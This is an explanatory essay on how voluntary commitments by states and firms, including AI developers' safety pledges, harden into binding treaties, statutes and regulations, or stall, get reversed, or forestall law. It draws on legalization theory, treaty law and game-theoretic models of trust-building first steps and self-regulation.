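# How voluntary commitments become binding rules, and how they are reversed

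## What separates a voluntary commitment from a binding regime?

A voluntary commitment is a stated promise by a state or company that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. Governments and companies often respond to a danger with such a promise before anyone makes a law. A nuclear power may announce a moratorium (a temporary halt) on weapons tests, usually without a treaty. Ministers may issue a joint declaration at the end of a summit, or an industry may adopt a code of conduct. Since 2023, several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. A binding regime, by contrast, consists of rules that their subjects have a legal duty to obey, with some means of checking for breaches and responding to them.

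Some voluntary commitments become binding regimes. Others stay voluntary, or their makers weaken them, and voluntary commitments can also replace binding rules. The question in all these cases is whether a limited first step makes a fuller rule more likely than it would otherwise have been.

Much of the evidence concerns soft law, the written norms, codes and declarations that guide conduct without being legally binding. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) treat it as a spectrum from fully binding treaties to purely political positions. They compare it with the letter of intent that two firms sign before a deal. Large firms rarely leave an important final agreement in that form, but states routinely do. A non-binding text between governments may therefore be a first step towards a treaty, or it may be the final agreement the parties wanted.

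### Three ways in which a rule can be hard

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides the standard vocabulary, dividing the "hardness" of a rule into obligation, precision and delegation.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds its subjects. It is strongest when a treaty imposes an unconditional duty, and weakest in texts whose drafters expressly deny any intent to create legal duties, such as the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security. Many treaty provisions fall in between. Parties to the UN climate convention, for example, must act on greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own national priorities and circumstances. Legal obligation matters even without a police force to enforce it, because an injured party gains claims and remedies, and the other side has to argue from the rule's text and purpose instead of simply citing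 its own interests.

A rule is more precise the less room it leaves for reasonable disagreement about what it requires. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but it is hard to say what would breach that commitment.

Delegation means giving a third party, such as a court, an arbitrator or an agency, authority to interpret a rule, apply it or settle disputes about it. Without such a third party, the actors a rule governs usually interpret it themselves, so vague wording works in their favour, but it can work against them when a court has that authority. For example, the US Sherman Antitrust Act forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and judges have worked out what that very general phrase covers.

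Abbott and colleagues rated a range of real agreements, and most combinations turn up.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Competition rules of the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
| 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | High | High | Low |
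| 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the 1992 UN programme on environment and development | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act | Low | High | Low |

An agreement can also move along one scale without moving along the others. The 1985 ozone convention was vague, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol added precise duties but still delegated little authority. Agreements can also move down the scales, as happened in monetary affairs when governments replaced fixed exchange rates with floating ones.

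None of the three scales measures how much a rule demands. Abbott and colleagues left stringency out on purpose, since a non-binding declaration and a treaty can have identical content. A more precise rule can also be less strict. In their example, drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour understand "drive slowly" to mean 40. A speed limit of 55 is far more precise, but it lets them go faster.

Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal status from its substance, meaning the depth of policy change it requires, and from its arrangements for monitoring. One of its examples is the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear arms. By the White House's own account, the treaty codified, or wrote into law, reductions that the American and Russian presidents had already announced. The treaty made the cuts legally binding without changing their size.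 If a treaty codified smaller cuts than those promised, the commitment would become law and get weaker at the same time.

Raustiala also rejects the idea that legal obligation comes in degrees, arguing that an agreement either binds or does not. Both views are useful for tracing what becomes of a promise. Whether anyone can bring a legal claim is usually a yes-or-no matter, but what the claim is worth depends on escape clauses and loose wording, which vary by degree.

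Legal status also does not determine whether parties comply. The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty on strategic weapons, but Guzman and Meyer note that it and the Soviet Union both kept to the treaty's limits for several years.

### How a treaty comes to bind, and how a state leaves it

A treaty becomes binding in stages, and a commitment can stall at any of them. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets out the rules.

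The first step in joining most major treaties is signature, which fixes the text and shows that the state is willing to continue, but does not yet bind it to the treaty's terms. Under Article 18, however, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

After signing a treaty, a state consents to its obligations by ratifying it. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the interval gives governments time to win approval at home and pass whatever legislation the treaty requires.

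A state that has ratified a treaty is not bound by it until the treaty enters into force, and the text normally sets the conditions for that. Many treaties require a fixed number of ratifications. Some also require that particular states be among them, so a few holdouts can keep a widely ratified treaty from taking effect. If the text sets no conditions, every state that negotiated the treaty has to consent to be bound before it enters into force.

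From then on the parties must perform the treaty in good faith, and a change of government or domestic law does not excuse them. A party may lawfully withdraw on the terms the treaty sets, or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A treaty can be hard in every other respect and still be easy to leave. Most arms control treaties have a clause that lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and Abbott and colleagues point out that the withdrawing state is the judge of that.

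Whether a document is legally binding depends on what its parties intended, and its title is a poor guide to that. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, diplomats often choose the word "declaration" to show that they intend no legal obligation. But the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

### Statutes, regulations and executive orders

Within a country, which body made a rule largely determines who can undo it. The United States, where much of the argument over AI takes place, has three main forms of rule.

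A statute is a law that the legislature passes. Repealing it takes another statute, though a court may strike it down if it conflicts with the constitution.

A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under power the legislature has given it. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes such rules as having the force and effect of law. Bowers and Sheffner's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (2021) explains that an agency generally has to publish a proposal, let the public comment and review the comments before it issues a regulation. According to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), the agency must generally repeat this process to repeal one. That takes time and gives opponents of the repeal a chance to fight it, so regulations are somewhat hard to remove even when a new administration dislikes them.

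An executive order is a written directive from the President. It has legal force only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). A later President can generally revoke it with a signature. For example, George W. Bush revoked a 1993 Clinton order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in January 2009 (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*). An executive order may therefore bind people as firmly as a regulation but be about as easy to reverse as a voluntary commitment. Congress can make the order's content last by codifying it in a statute.

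### An invented example: the safety plan

A company might announce in a press statement that before every product release it will publish a full safety plan, have an outside laboratory check the plan, and hold back the release if the laboratory objects. Nobody can legally enforce this promise, though customers, employees and journalists can embarrass the company for breaking it. A law against misleading buyers or investors might apply to an outright lie, but it would punish the deception, not the missing plan. The company can cancel the promise whenever it likes by issuing a new statement or quietly editing its website.

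A year later, at a government ceremony, the company and ten competitors sign a pledge to publish safety plans before "major" releases and seek outside checks "where appropriate". There is still no court that can enforce the pledge, and each company can still leave on its own. But more people are watching, and the minister who hosted the ceremony has a reason to complain if a company drops out.

Next, a government department changes its terms of purchase so that it buys only from suppliers that have published a plan. The department can then enforce the promise by refusing to sign, withholding payment or ending the contract, and a court can hear a dispute over the terms. Outsiders who are worried about the product generally cannot enforce the promise. The department can drop the condition by rewriting its terms, and if the terms rest on an executive order, the next President can remove them.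 The company can also avoid the condition by no longer selling to the government.

Finally the legislature passes a statute. Every company above a certain size must publish a summary of its safety plan once a year, with trade secrets removed. A regulator can fine companies that do not, and the courts hear appeals. A company can no longer cancel the commitment itself. Only the legislature can repeal the duty, although a court might strike it down, or a regulator that lacks money or interest might not enforce it. If a US state passed the statute, Congress could also displace it with a national law, which is known as federal preemption.

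Measured by obligation, precision and delegation, the promise ends up much closer to hard law than it began. But it no longer includes the outside laboratory or the undertaking to hold back a release. Whether it counts as a success or a failure therefore depends on whether one looks only at its legal form or cares mainly about the laboratory's veto.

### Hardening, stalling, reversal and forestalling

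A commitment hardens when it moves towards legal obligation, more precise duties or outside enforcement. A reader can recognise hardening by comparing the earlier and later texts and looking for a duty that an outsider can now enforce or that leaves less room for interpretation.

A voluntary commitment stalls when it stays in place but the fuller agreement it was meant to lead to does not follow. The sign is a stated next stage, such as a follow-up treaty or a promised bill, that is long overdue.

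In a reversal, someone weakens a commitment by deleting a duty or adding an exception, withdraws from it, or replaces it with something less binding, such as a promise instead of a rule. Some clauses of the safety plan hardened at the same time as others were reversed, so it is useful to track the parts of a commitment separately.

Forestalling means making a voluntary commitment in order to prevent or delay a binding rule. Unlike the other three, it describes a purpose, so the evidence for it is in the timing and the lobbying. The promise appears while a bill or treaty is under discussion, and its makers cite it as a reason to wait. The attempt can fail, as when a company offers a pledge to prevent a statute and legislators then copy the pledge into the statute.

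### Why the order of events proves little

A law that follows a promise did not necessarily result from it. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, for instance, traces requirements of the European Union's AI Act back to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. That is decent evidence of where the ideas came from, but it doesn't show whether the EU would have legislated without the guidelines, or how soon.

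A frightening accident can lead to a pledge within weeks and a statute within years, without the pledge contributing to the statute. An expected law may also prompt a pledge, when a company promises early what it will soon have to do anyway.

States choose which commitments to make and in what form, which makes it hard to compare voluntary commitments with binding ones. States that would have to change the most are less likely to join an agreement, as Raustiala observes, so those that sign a voluntary commitment may be the ones that would have accepted a binding rule anyway. Guzman and Meyer argue that states prefer soft law when they are unsure that today's rule will suit them later, or when the likely losses from breaking a binding rule outweigh the benefit of deterring breaches. If they are right, soft law is most common in areas where a full treaty was least likely from the start, and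 the fact that few commitments there became binding would not show that starting with soft law does harm. Even for rules already in place, Abbott and colleagues concede that the effects of legal status are hard to isolate, because states also comply out of concern for their reputation or for what others will do in return.

Two accounts of the safety plan fit the same four dates. In one, legislators did not know what to require until they had read a few published plans, and they modeled the statute on the company's promise. In the other, a bill that included the laboratory check was ready before the press statement, the pledge persuaded wavering members to wait, and the statute that eventually passed was later and weaker than the bill they had shelved. Deciding between these accounts requires evidence beyond the order of events: drafts and vote counts from before the promise, officials' statements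 at the time about why they waited or acted, and comparisons with similar industries or countries where nobody promised anything.

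## Why would a limited first step lead to a fuller agreement?

A law can follow a promise without being caused by it, so anyone who credits the promise has to explain how it helped. There are four usual explanations. Each side can learn from a first step whether the other keeps its word. The step can show that a rule is workable. It can create a group of officials, inspectors and firms who would lose something if the rule disappeared. And it can make the firms that comply want a law that binds the ones that don't. Game theorists have worked out the first explanation in the most detail, starting from the prisoner's dilemma.

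### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the highest payoff, T (temptation), and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). If both cooperate, each gets R (reward), and if both defect, each gets P (punishment). Since T is larger than R and P is larger than S, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two states deciding whether to stop building a weapon can be in this position, and so can two companies deciding whether to pay for a safety check.

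In a single round, neither player has a reason to cooperate. If they meet repeatedly, a player who defects now can lose the other's cooperation later. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the present value of one unit of payoff received a round later. It lies between 0 and 1, and is low when players are impatient or expect the relationship to end soon.

Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. A player who keeps cooperating gets R every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

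δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

A modest agreement is no easier to sustain than an ambitious one just because less is at stake. If all the payoffs shrink to a tenth, the threshold becomes (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.4 − 0), which is still 0.5, because the gain from cheating and the value of the future cooperation that the cheat gives up shrink by the same proportion. A small first step has to help in some other way.

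### What a small first round buys

The threshold applies when each player knows the other will reciprocate. Parties to a first agreement often don't know that, and a small first round lets them find out while risking little.

Suppose a player thinks its partner is a reciprocator with probability q and otherwise always defects. A reciprocator cooperates for as long as the player does. The payoffs are those above and δ is 0.5. The player plans to cooperate until the partner defects, and compares the result with having no agreement, which is worth 0.

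If the players start at full stakes, a player facing a reciprocator gains 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, for a total of 4. A player facing a defector loses 1, once. If q is the probability that the other player is a reciprocator, the expected value is 4q − (1 − q), or 5q − 1, which is positive only if q is above 20%.

Now suppose the first round is at one-tenth stakes and each player moves to full stakes only if the other cooperates. A reciprocator is worth 0.2 in the first round and 4 × 0.5 = 2 after that. A defector causes a loss of only 0.1. The expected value is 2.2q − 0.1(1 − q), or 2.3q − 0.1, which is positive when q is above about 4%.

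| Chance that the partner reciprocates | Full stakes at once | One-tenth stakes first |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.85 | −0.03 |
| 10% | −0.50 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.36 |
| 33⅓% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.05 |

Starting small loses the player 1.8 with a reciprocator, because it delays full cooperation, and saves 0.9 with a defector. The small start is therefore better when q, the probability that the other party is a reciprocator, is below one third. Above that, the player should go straight to the full agreement. A cautious first step therefore suits parties who distrust each other, while those who already trust each other mostly lose time by taking it.

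*Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* similarly recommends that governments move from one small agreement to the next, so that neither side loses much in finding out whether the other is sincere. The paper also warns that distrustful policy-makers may dismiss the other side's cooperative signals. For the test to work, then, each side must be willing to change its mind. Each must also be able to see what the other did, so verification is important even when the first step is trivial.

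### Partners who cooperate while little is at stake

In the example, the untrustworthy partner defects in the small round and so reveals that it can't be trusted. A shrewder one would cooperate until the stakes were high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

A partner with a discount factor of 0.4 is below the threshold for keeping a full agreement. If it defects in the one-tenth round, it gets 0.4 and nothing afterwards. If it cooperates in that round and defects in the next, it gets 0.2 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.8, so it will wait. If every untrustworthy partner does the same, the player learns nothing from the first round and reaches full stakes with the same q it started with. Going ahead is then still worthwhile only if q is above 20%. This partner would defect at once only if the first round were at more than four-fifths of full stakes, which is too large to count as a small step.

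The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a first step is a useful signal only if an exploiter would lose too much by imitating it. The central result of his *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's model. In a security dilemma, states that mean each other no harm end up in conflict because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. In the model, a trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from cheating a cooperator, so it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. An untrustworthy player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from cheating. Both types get 0 from mutual defection and −1 from being cheated. They therefore face the same risk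 when they cooperate, but only the untrustworthy player also gives up a gain from cheating.

Let t be the probability that the other player is trustworthy, and let α be the size of the first round relative to the second. Suppose that trustworthy players cooperate in the first round, and that everyone treats a player who defects then as untrustworthy.

- An untrustworthy player who defects at once expects 2αt. If it pretends to be trustworthy, it expects α(2t − 1) in the first round and 2t from cheating in the second. Defecting at once is better when α is above 2t.
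- A trustworthy player who cooperates expects α(3t − 1) in the first round and 2t in the second. If it defects, it expects αt. Cooperating is better when α is below 2t/(1 − 2t), or at any α if t is at least one half.

Between those two limits, cooperation in the first round is good evidence of trustworthiness. If t is one third, the first round should be between two-thirds and twice the size of the second. If t is 10%, α must be between 0.2 and 0.25. The range never disappears, which is why Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can always find a suitable signal, however much they distrust each other at first. But it gets very narrow, and real governments don't know t to the nearest few per cent.

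Offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about one another, doubt that such signals exist in practice. They expect a concession to be either so small that a hostile state would make it too or too risky for a peaceful state to make.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory experiment with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. They randomly varied the first-round stakes and the chance that each player was trustworthy. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the model predicts. Fewer than 60% of cooperative signals came from trustworthy players when the first round was one-fifth the size of the second, compared with nearly 85% when it was twice as large.

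But players cooperated far less than predicted. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, pairs in which both were trustworthy still ended in conflict 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for governments, but the conditions were unusually favorable to the model, because players knew the payoffs and exactly what the other player had done. The experiment supports Kydd's claim that a well-chosen first step helps, but it suggests that deep distrust is a more serious obstacle than his argument implies.

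### Graduated reciprocation: making the first move without a deal

In the cases so far, both sides took the first step together, which already requires some agreement. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to begin without any agreement. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

One side publicly announces a modest concession, along with its purpose and date. It then carries out the concession on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and invites a response without dictating what it should be. The concession should be easy for the other side to verify and must not leave the initiator unable to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the initiator offers something larger. If the other side does nothing, the initiator may continue for a while with more small concessions.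 If the other side takes advantage, the initiator retaliates just enough to restore the earlier position and leaves the offer open. The best-known similar case is President Kennedy's 1963 pause in atmospheric nuclear testing.

A government following GRIT keeps making concessions for a while even if the other side doesn't reciprocate, instead of simply copying its last move. If two rivals copy each other and each waits for the other to cooperate first, both can keep defecting indefinitely. A rival that suspects the first concession is a trick may also change its mind after a second and third.

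By Kydd's reasoning, however, the early concessions in Osgood's plan aren't strong evidence of good intentions. Osgood wanted them to be safe, and a hostile state could also make a safe concession without much risk. They may still start a conversation. Announcing them publicly strengthens the evidence somewhat, because a government that breaks a dated promise embarrasses itself. Most of the evidence has to come from the later steps, when the initiator gives up something that an exploiter would want to keep. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies this reasoning to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

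### Steps that nobody can undo

A betrayed player in these examples can always return to defecting, but some real steps are much harder to reverse. A state that has destroyed complex weapons may struggle to rebuild them, and one that has scrapped its fishing boats can't easily resume overfishing.

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study the extreme case, in which two players choose a level of cooperation in every round and can raise it but never lower it. Each player benefits from the other's cooperation but is made worse off by its own.

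Cooperation is safer in one respect when neither player can reverse what it has already done, but neither can then punish a cheat by withdrawing cooperation. The only penalty left is to refuse to go further. The players can't jump straight to full cooperation, because each would rather stay put while the other jumps, and there would be no later steps to withhold. An agreed last step fails too, because a player could skip it without being penalised. Cooperation therefore has to keep rising towards a limit that it never reaches.

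That limit may be below the level that would be best for both. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, each player receives a benefit equal to the other's level of cooperation and bears a cost equal to half the square of its own. Both would do best at a level of 1. If δ is 0.8, the best path they can sustain starts at 0.4, continues with 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, and rises towards 0.8. Close to the ideal level, a further joint step gains the players very little because the extra benefit barely exceeds the extra cost, but a player who skips its own part still saves all of that cost. The limit is the level at which the cost of a small joint increase, divided by its benefit, equals δ. In this example, an extra unit costs c at level c and always brings a benefit of 1, so the limit is δ.

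The shortfall can make little difference to the players. At a level of 0.8 each player gets 0.48 per round, compared with 0.5 at the ideal level, and the gap closes as players become more patient. If each unit of cooperation requires the same sacrifice and brings the same benefit up to a fixed target, sufficiently patient players approach the target itself, although less patient ones don't cooperate at all. The shortfall matters more when a large benefit arrives only on completion. The players never take the last step, so they never receive that benefit, however patient they are. Gradual disarmament would have this problem if most of the danger remained until the last weapon was gone.

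Lockwood and Thomas also find that a little reversibility helps cooperation. It increases both the gain from cheating and the severity of punishment, but in their model the second effect is larger. With any reversibility, sufficiently patient players can cooperate fully at once. So this argument for gradual steps depends on whether the parties can take back what they give up. It applies to dismantling warheads, but hardly at all to a policy that a company can quickly rewrite.

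### Starting with a few committed members

A first step can also be limited in membership. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, note that many multilateral organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope for, and argue that designing them that way can be rational.

One way a limited first step can lead to a fuller agreement is for the most willing states to set terms that others must accept when they join. In a hypothetical case, five states want to cut a shared pollutant by 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and every decision needs unanimous consent. If all five negotiate together, the least willing state can hold the treaty down to about 10 per cent. If the three most willing states begin alone, they can settle on 30 per cent. The other two may join later, but only on those terms. The same unanimity rule then protects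 the higher target, because any member can block a proposal to weaken it.

This works only if the reluctant states eventually decide that joining is worthwhile. They might join because the founders have made the cuts cheaper, or because members get something that outsiders don't, as when the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with non-members. If outsiders benefit from cleaner air without making cuts themselves, they may never join. Until the others join, the founders must also be able to act alone, which is harder when their competitors are outside the agreement.

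### Showing that a rule is workable

Even parties who trust each other may hesitate to write a law when nobody knows what it should require. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI Action Summit, Wildeford presents a voluntary trial as the way for legislators to find out. He cites aviation as a precedent, where airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations and the US government later built formal regulations on them. In the similar path he describes for AI, individual companies write internal policies, governments and groups of companies agree on broad goals, and the practices that work become normal in the industry. Legislators then codify those practices if too few companies follow them or if they prove inadequate.

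Courts can strengthen such a practice before any legislature acts. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. As Wildeford notes, a precaution that began as a promise can therefore become part of the standard of reasonable care, and a company that omits it may have to pay damages if someone is hurt.

A trial is informative only if outsiders can see what companies did and what it cost them. A pledge to act "responsibly" is too vague for a legislator to copy into law. A trial is also evidence only about what companies tried. In the earlier example of the company safety plan, a year of published plans would show that publishing is practical, but not whether an outside laboratory could hold back a product without causing chaos. Firms that volunteer also tend to be those for which a practice is cheapest, so their costs may understate what other firms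 would pay under a law.

Learning by trial and error also takes time. Airlines and regulators had decades, and could study each crash before writing the next rule. Wildeford doubts the same will be possible with AI, because AI is advancing so quickly and a severe enough first failure might leave no chance to learn from it. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good place to start, but governments may have to step in earlier than they usually would.

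### People and firms with a stake in the rule

A first step can also change what the parties want. Chisik (1998) models this for trade. When two countries lower tariffs a little, firms specialise and invest in capacity that is useful mainly for trade with the partner. They can't recover that money if the tariffs return, so breaking the agreement becomes more expensive. The two governments can then sustain lower tariffs than before, and cooperation that began slowly deepens. In the threshold above, the first step lowers P, the payoff after cooperation breaks down, which lowers the discount factor that cooperation requires. A small step can therefore make a larger one possible even when both sides trusted each other from the start.

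A safety rule can build support in a similar way. An inspectorate employs people whose budgets and careers depend on the rule, and who know best where it falls short. Testing laboratories hire staff and buy equipment because they expect more work. Officials who negotiated the first agreement want to be remembered for negotiating a second. A press statement alone has none of these effects. The first step has to fund an organisation or prompt an investment, and last long enough for people to depend on it.

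Firms that keep a voluntary promise have a more immediate reason to want a law. Wildeford describes competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that ignores safety moves faster, spends less and may take market share from those that don't. For example, a company might spend 3 million a year on safety tests and lose another 2 million in sales to a rival that skips them. A law requiring both to run the same tests would cost the company nothing extra and could win back the lost sales, while the rival would have to spend an extra 3 million a year.

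The careful company will lobby for that law only if it expects to go on testing anyway. If it can drop the tests without much embarrassment, it saves the 3 million and no longer needs a law. The law also has to cover the competitors it worries about, so a national statute is less attractive when the main rival is abroad. Even then, it wants a law that matches what it already does. If legislators proposed tests costing 10 million, it would have the same kind of reason to object as its rival.

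## Why would a limited first step prevent a fuller agreement?

A company that already runs safety tests may welcome a law that requires the same tests, but it may prefer no law at all. Its voluntary promise can sometimes prevent a law by satisfying enough of the people who were asking for one. Economists have modelled this with the tools they use to study how established firms keep newcomers out of a market.

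### Promising enough to make a campaign not worthwhile

The model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) depends on the fact that campaigning for a law is expensive. People who want stricter rules have to find one another, raise money and hire lobbyists before they can influence anyone. In the model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees the cut and decides whether to pay the cost of organising. If it does, both sides lobby and the legislature sets a compulsory standard; otherwise, the voluntary cut stands.

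An invented example shows how firms choose the size of a voluntary cut. Suppose each tonne of pollution removed is worth 1 million to the public and costs the firms 0.5 million. A campaign for a law costs the public 4 million, and the firms spend 1 million opposing it. If the firms have promised nothing, the campaign produces a law requiring a cut of 10 tonnes. Firms that have already paid for part of a cut have less reason to fight the rest, so assume that every 4 tonnes of voluntary cuts add 1 tonne to what the law would require.

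| | Tonnes removed | Public's gain after campaign costs (millions) | Firms' total cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise, and a campaign produces a law | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Voluntary cut of 8 tonnes, and a campaign anyway | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Voluntary cut of 8 tonnes, and no campaign | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Once the firms have cut 8 tonnes, a campaign would win the public another 4 tonnes of cuts, worth exactly what the campaign costs, so the public has no reason to start one. If the firms had cut any less, a campaign would have been worthwhile.

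The law never passes, and 2 more tonnes of pollution remain than if the firms had promised nothing. Yet both sides are 2 million better off, because neither has to pay for a political fight. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which this happens. They also note that this differs from ordinary competition, where an established firm deters a newcomer by making the newcomer's prospects worse. Here the firms cut so much that the public would be better off even if it did campaign. If voluntary cuts did not soften the firms' opposition to a law, a cut of 6 tonnes would be enough to prevent the campaign, and the public would gain only the 6 million it could have had anyway.

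Firms have to promise more to prevent a campaign when the public can organise cheaply. If a campaign cost 7 million, a voluntary cut of 4 tonnes would prevent it. If it cost 10 million, the firms wouldn't need to promise anything. Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction on releases of toxic chemicals in different US states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases more in states where membership was higher.

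This is reasonable evidence that firms respond to the threat of a law, but it doesn't show that their cuts stopped any law from passing. A state with many conservationists may also have many people willing to sue a polluter or boycott its products. Innes and Sam (2008) list the risk of lawsuits, the risk of boycotts and the hope of fewer inspections as possible motives for voluntary cuts. Any of these could produce the same pattern in a state where nobody had proposed a bill.

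A weak agreement may also result from the failure to pass a stronger law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers schemes in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Earlier models had treated these schemes as a low-cost way to pre-empt inefficient regulation. In Lyon's model, a government may use them because political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible. Weak agreements would then be common in places without strong laws, even if the agreements had never prevented such laws.

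### When public attention moves elsewhere

In the example, the public can still campaign if the firms break their promise. If the firms reduced their cut from 8 tonnes to 5, a new campaign would be worth its 4 million cost. But campaign groups tend to lose members and donors after an apparent victory, and journalists turn to other stories. If restarting the campaign costs 7 million, the firms can reduce their cut to 4 tonnes without provoking one, provided they can undo their earlier cuts. The public then gains only 4 million a round, compared with the 6 million it would have gained by insisting on a law at the start.

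A partial measure is most likely to prevent a fuller agreement when it removes the most visible part of the harm. For example, public concern about nuclear fallout fell after the 1963 treaty moved most tests underground. Some of that concern might have faded anyway, since few campaigns keep public attention for long.

A modest first agreement can also keep attention on a problem. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) observes that critics often dismiss a loose treaty as the lowest common denominator, although it may be the start of more serious and concerted work. That is more likely if the agreement creates regular occasions for scrutiny. A company that has to publish its emissions every year gives journalists a reason to keep asking about them, whereas a single announcement soon drops out of the news.

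### Good compliance with undemanding rules

Governments seem to keep most of their treaties, usually without much threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that this may show only that most treaties require little. If so, compliance with a modest agreement gives little reason to expect that governments would keep a more demanding one built on it.

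They compare treaties to school concerts. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by three-quarters and fifteen in a district that hasn't. She counts equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to break. A high rate of compliance with existing treaties therefore can't show how states would behave under a more demanding one.

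Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth, the equivalent of musical difficulty, as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the researchers suggest estimating it from conditions when the treaty was signed or from the trend before then, though they acknowledge that both estimates are crude.

In one illustration of the argument, two countries each charge a 100 per cent tariff and are considering equal reductions. Both gain more from a deeper cut, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gain. To deter cheating on a 5 per cent reduction, each country must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods. Even if any breach ends cooperation for ever, the largest reduction the countries can sustain is about 37 per cent.

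The earlier finding that a small agreement is no easier to sustain than a large one assumed that all the payoffs shrink by the same proportion. But a deeper treaty might raise the value of mutual compliance from 1 to 5 and the extra gain from cheating from 0.1 to 5. If the payoff is 0 after cooperation breaks down, the discount factor each side needs then rises from about 0.09 to 0.5, so partners who easily kept the first treaty might be unable to keep the second.

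A good record of compliance with a shallow treaty can hinder a deeper one. If governments conclude from that record that they don't need penalties, they won't create any, and only undemanding treaties will be sustainable.

Downs and colleagues find signs of this in several fields. The SALT II treaty would have let the superpowers' nuclear arsenals grow by 50–70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came before governments had ratified it. Trade rules, by contrast, became more demanding and easier to enforce at the same time. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, adopts rulings unless every member objects, and can authorise retaliation. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the more demanding rules without this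 protection against cheating.

Some of the evidence fits the theory less well. The treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic arsenals at the end of the Cold War were deep but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues suggest that these treaties may have been less demanding than they looked, because the Soviet system they were meant to restrain was disappearing. That is plausible, but the theory becomes hard to test if every deep treaty without penalties can be explained this way. Governments also tightened the ozone rules from 1990 onwards, despite a shallow start.

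### Are most breaches deliberate?

Downs and colleagues were criticising an argument Chayes and Chayes had made three years earlier, that states often break treaties without having decided that cheating would benefit them. The wording may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or administrative capacity to comply, or social and economic conditions may have changed beyond its control. On this view, penalties do little about these causes, and clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more open reporting should do more.

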